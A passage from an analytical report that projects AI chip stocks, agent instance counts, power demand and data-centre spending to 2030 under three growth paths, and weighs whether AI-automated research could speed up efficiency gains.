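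The slow path follows the supplier forecasts. Companies buy 30 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026, in line with the recent growth in sales, and 60 million in 2027, as Dean expected. After that, sales grow by a factor of only 1.7 a year, because the share of the world's wafers used for AI chips can no longer rise rapidly. Sales reach about 290 million H100e in 2030.

| Path | Growth over five years | Stock at end of 2030 (H100e) |
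|---|---|---|
| Fast | 454 times | 9.1 billion |
| Middle | 98 times | 2.0 billion |
| Slow | 34 times | 670 million |

The fast path projects a stock of 68 million H100e at the end of 2026, which already looks too high because recent sales suggest about 50 million. The capacity to run agents, however, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026 because newer chips had more memory and better networks. The projection assumes that instances per H100e will stay constant, since Rubin increases arithmetic performance more than memory.

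### Instances in 2030

The three kinds of count need different assumptions:

- A fixed model is Kimi K2.6 with the same context, speed and software as in 2025. Only the hardware grows.
- For a fixed capability, the work needed to match Kimi halves every year, a 32-fold gain by 2030.
- For the best model of the day, the number of weights used per token doubles every year and contexts grow 1.5 times. Better serving methods save a factor of 1.5, so the work per instance doubles each year and is 32 times as large by 2030.

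The efficiency gain assumed here for a fixed capability is lower than the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms. Their rate would compound to 243-fold over five years, so a model as capable as Kimi would use about 130 million weights per token instead of 32 billion. That seems too optimistic. With a twofold yearly gain, the model would use 1 billion.

The best model of 2030 would use about 1 trillion weights per token and have contexts of about 190,000 tokens. Multiplying growth in model size by growth in context length assumes that chips process each input from the beginning. Reusing caches would reduce that work but require more memory.

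| Path | Fixed model | Fixed capability | Best model of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 77 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.4 billion |
| Middle | 17 billion | 530 billion | 520 million |
| Slow | 5.7 billion | 180 billion | 180 million |

These counts assume that every chip runs one model. If a fifth of the capacity serves the leading models and produces half of its possible output, the counts fall by a factor of ten. The slow path then supports 18 million generating instances of the best model in 2030, about the same as in 2025, because there is 34 times as much hardware but each instance requires 32 times as much work.

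Starting from the shortest contexts instead of the middle ones multiplies every count by 3.4, and starting from the longest divides it by 12. The last column is more useful for estimating growth than absolute counts, because Kimi was smaller than the best closed models at the start.

### The electricity test

The power needed grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt:

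growth in power = growth in computing capacity / growth in capacity per watt

If computing capacity per watt grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, it rises 5.4-fold in five years, and the middle path's 98-fold growth in computing capacity requires 18 times as much power. If capacity per watt grows by a factor of 1.34 each year, the rate for leading supercomputers, the middle path requires 23 times as much power.

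The table starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figure of about 30 GW for the total capacity of AI data centres, as reported by the website Aigazine. The 20 million H100e sold by then would need only about 22 GW at OpenAI's ratio of computing to power. Cooling and other overheads could explain much of the gap, since Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's disclosures cover only computing equipment.

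| Power needed (GW) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 73 | 177 | 430 | 1,040 | 2,530 |
| Middle path | 54 | 96 | 171 | 305 | 545 |
| Slow path | 54 | 84 | 115 | 149 | 187 |

Forecasts of the power available in 2030 are much lower than the figures in the table's upper rows. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that data-centre demand could reach 156 GW, as The Information reported. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI projected that AI capacity in the United States would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. If the country kept its 72% share of computing, worldwide AI capacity would be roughly 70 GW.

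An International Energy Agency scenario is lower still, with data centres using 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI, according to Our World in Data. If the world uses about 33,000 terawatt-hours that year, AI would draw roughly 55 GW on average. The chips bought by the end of 2026 could draw almost that much at full load, so the scenario now looks too low.

If the limit is 156 GW, the fast path exceeds it in 2027, the middle path in 2028 and the slow path in 2030. The slow path's result is within the margin of error, since it would need only 137 GW in 2030 if it started from 22 GW. McKinsey's figure is also a forecast of demand, and power companies might build more if customers paid for it. If the limit were doubled to 312 GW, the fast path would exceed it in 2028 and the middle path in 2030, while the slow path would stay below it through 2030.

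The fast path would need about 2,530 GW in 2030, which no plausible building programme could supply. Dean puts the capacity of all American power stations at about 1,350 GW in 2027.

### The money test

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle said they would spend about $750 billion on AI data centres in 2026, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Dividing that by sales of 30 million H100e gives about $25,000 per H100e, including buildings and networks. This estimate is rough because other companies also buy chips and some of the spending is for later capacity. In the table, the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, in line with the recent improvement in chips' performance per dollar.

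| Spending (trillion dollars) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 1.2 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 14 | 33 |
| Middle path | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Slow path | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The five companies' operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year, as The Decoder reported, and was about to fall behind their capital spending in 2026. If it was also about $750 billion that year, it will reach $1.7 trillion in 2030 at the same growth rate. By June 2026, the companies had raised another $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, a pace of more than $500 billion a year.

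Cash flow plus $500 billion of outside money would provide $1.4 trillion in 2027, $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $2.2 trillion in 2030. The fast path would cost more than the available funding in 2027, and the middle path would in 2028. The slow path would stay within it throughout.

Lenders may be willing to provide much more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment.

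Suppliers carry much of the risk. Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, would cover $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The companies behind the deal want to use the same structure to finance more than 20 GW of capacity through 2028.

That structure may be hard to repeat so many times. Broadcom's largest possible loss on the first deal is reportedly $29 billion, so the same guarantee for 20 GW could expose it to as much as $580 billion. The two parts of Anthropic's expansion together cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the Nvidia chief executive's upper figure of $50 billion. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the middle path would need $1.9 trillion in 2027 and fail a year earlier. The slow path would still pass, though narrowly in 2027.

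If AI developers earned $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, as Li and Bye's extrapolation implies, that revenue could pay for the middle path's chips through 2028. But spending on that path in 2030 would still exceed 5% of the world's present economic output, and the extra revenue would not solve the power shortage.

If a projected growth path cannot be sustained, growth slows to the rate that available power and funding allow. With 156 GW of power in 2030, the stock could be about 28 times its 2025 level, and with 312 GW about 56 times.

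### When the leading laboratories run out of share

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the running chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the chip stock tripled in 2025.

A company's share grows by the ratio of the two rates:

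share after t years = starting share × (company's growth / stock's growth)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's May 2026 illustration, the two companies' computing power quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, so a combined share of 20% doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The share reaches 100% sooner if the world's stock grows more slowly. Starting from 20% at the end of 2025, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world by about the middle of 2029 on the middle path and during 2028 on the slow one.

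They would hit a limit before then, because other AI developers also want chips and cloud companies have promised many of theirs to customers under long contracts. A developer can sometimes take over a competitor's capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in 2025, to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and the whole of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e.

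Once the laboratories can't increase their share of total AI computing capacity, their own capacity can grow only as fast as the total. On the slow path, their growth would fall from fourfold to about 1.8-fold a year. To sustain fourfold growth, chipmakers would have to expand much faster. With performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

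The effect on the number of instances of the best model would be even larger. If the work per instance doubles every year, a laboratory that quadruples its computing each year can double the number of instances of its best model each year. If its computing grows only 1.8-fold a year, the number falls by about 10% a year, unless the laboratory moves chips from research to running models or accepts slower growth in model size and context.

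AI progress would continue even if spending on chips stayed constant. The stock of chips would keep growing for years, new chips would still be better than old ones, and companies could train new models with the same amount of computing.

Judging by its plans, OpenAI's share still seems to be rising. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for all AI on the slow path.

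### Which inputs matter most

For each input, the table shows the highest instance count divided by the lowest when only that input varies. The ranges for utilisation and growth in work per instance are assumptions, while the others come from published estimates and measurements.

| Input | Range | Highest count / lowest count |
|---|---|---|
| Model served in 2027 | DeepSeek V4 Pro or a frontier model | 11 to 58 |
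| Context length | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40 |
| Growth in work per instance of the best model | 1.5 to 3 times a year | 32 |
| Speed per instance | 64 to 141 tokens per second | 27 |
| Efficiency gain for a fixed capability | 1.7 to 3 times a year | 17 |
| Hardware path | Slow to fast | 14 |
| Share of time spent generating | 3.3% to 41% | 12 |
| Share of chips serving leading models | 20% to 80% | 4 |
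| Throughput of one rack | Measured or modelled | 4 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 70% | 2.3 |
| Chips running at the end of 2025 | 12 million to 20 million H100e | 1.7 |

The choice of hardware path matters less than it appears to in the table, because the fast path fails both tests early and the middle path gives only 2.9 times as many instances as the slow one. Context length has an effect more than ten times as large.

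Some inputs affect only one kind of count. The time an instance spends generating affects the number of instances in progress, but not the number generating at a given moment. The efficiency gain affects only the count for models of a fixed capability, and growth in work per instance affects only the count for the best model.

The inputs overlap, so multiplying all the ratios would exaggerate the uncertainty. For example, longer contexts probably account for part of the difference between DeepSeek and frontier models. Operators can choose the speed and limit the context, but nobody can quickly change the number of chips.

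### Where published projections fall

The counts of agents in the table are for generating instances of the best model with every chip in use.

| Projection | Date | Published value | Slow path | Middle path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock, Dean | End of 2027 | 100 million H100e | 110 million | 125 million |
| AI power, Dean | End of 2027 | 62 GW | 84 GW | 96 GW |
| Spending, Dean | 2027 | $1 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
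| Frontier agents, Li and Bye | End of 2027 | 33 million to 171 million | 230 million | 270 million |
| Data-centre power demand, McKinsey | 2030 | 156 GW | 187 GW | 545 GW |
| Growth in token use, Goldman Sachs | 2030 | 24 times | 34 times | 98 times |

Most published values are at or below the slow path, and financial analysts' forecasts are close to it. Analysts expect the five largest buyers' yearly capital spending to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, according to The Next Web (2026). If these buyers spent about $430 billion in 2025, they would spend roughly $960 billion in 2027.

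Dean's power estimate is lower because he expects each H100e to draw 550 watts in 2027, compared with about 770 on the slow path. Li and Bye's range is lower partly because frontier models are larger than Kimi. Their figure of 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek is about twice the 940 million Kimi instances the slow path supports in 2027.

The fast path grows at the same rate as Epoch AI's projection to 2032. That projection extends the growth in chips' capacity and doesn't include a check on whether there will be enough electricity or money.

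The slow path could support the token use that Goldman Sachs forecasts, even without better algorithms, if the average token needs no more chip time than in 2025. Tenfold yearly growth, the recent rate for Google's tokens, would soon exceed the slow path's capacity. At that rate, token use would grow 100,000-fold in five years, while the slow path supports about 1,100-fold growth if efficiency doubles every year.

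### Could software multiply instances on its own?

All three hardware paths take years to multiply the number of instances. Some forecasters think software improvements could do so much faster, because AI systems could take over the research that makes AI more efficient. Each efficiency gain would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would then improve efficiency again.

Whether this process speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes x times as much research as the one before. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the time for the next doubling changes by a factor of

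x / 2

If x is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9, about 7 and about 5 months. If x is 3, they take 18, 27 and about 40 months. Progress therefore accelerates when x is below 2 and slows when it is above 2.

In *AI 2027*, Dean lists AI systems that make research 4 times as fast in early 2027, 10 times as fast in the next quarter and 2,000 times as fast by the end of the year. If efficiency normally doubles each year, one year at 10 times the usual pace would multiply it by about 1,000. That is about 30 times the gain from five years on the slow hardware path.

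Even in that forecast, the number of copies only doubles during 2027, from 300,000 to 600,000, and each copy runs 1.9 times as fast. Total output therefore rises 3.7-fold, while the computing capacity assigned to these copies rises 2.5-fold, so each unit of capacity produces only about 1.5 times as many tokens. Most of the software progress goes into making each copy more capable.

The main argument against rapid growth is that researchers need computing capacity for experiments. A million H100e running at 40% of their 8-bit speed would take about 10 hours to repeat GPT-4's training. If a laboratory used a tenth of that capacity for experiments of this size, it could run about 80 a year, no matter how many AI researchers proposed ideas.

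A shortage of experiments can greatly weaken the feedback. If doubling the number of researchers multiplies research output by only 1.4, the time for the next doubling changes by a factor of x / 1.4 instead of x / 2. With x at 1.5, progress would slow slightly instead of accelerating.

Dean takes this limit into account. In his projection, the leading company uses 35% of its computing for experiments at the end of 2027 and only 6% to run AI researchers. He doesn't assign more computing to the researchers because the company already has plenty of research labour and too little capacity for experiments.

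Supporters of rapid growth can argue that experiments also need less compute as efficiency improves. Better researchers might choose more promising ideas, test them on small models and stop failed runs early. How much this helps depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. If they often don't, a laboratory still has to run tests on large models before it changes its best model.

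The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is inconclusive. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents doubled every month, but that doesn't prove that research got faster, and the agents still need people to direct and check them.

There is no clear evidence that efficiency gains have accelerated. Estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls each year vary too widely to show a recent change. By Nvidia's figure, token prices fell nearly 60% in six months, a rate of about sixfold a year. That is slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, though the two figures measure different things.

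How laboratories use their chips somewhat supports the argument about experiments. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments instead of final training runs, and that other laboratories did the same. In 2025, research as a whole still took about half of OpenAI's computing. A company that expected cheap research labour to replace experiments would have less reason to use so much computing on them. But these figures predate AI that can do most of a researcher's job, so they can't show what would happen with such AI.
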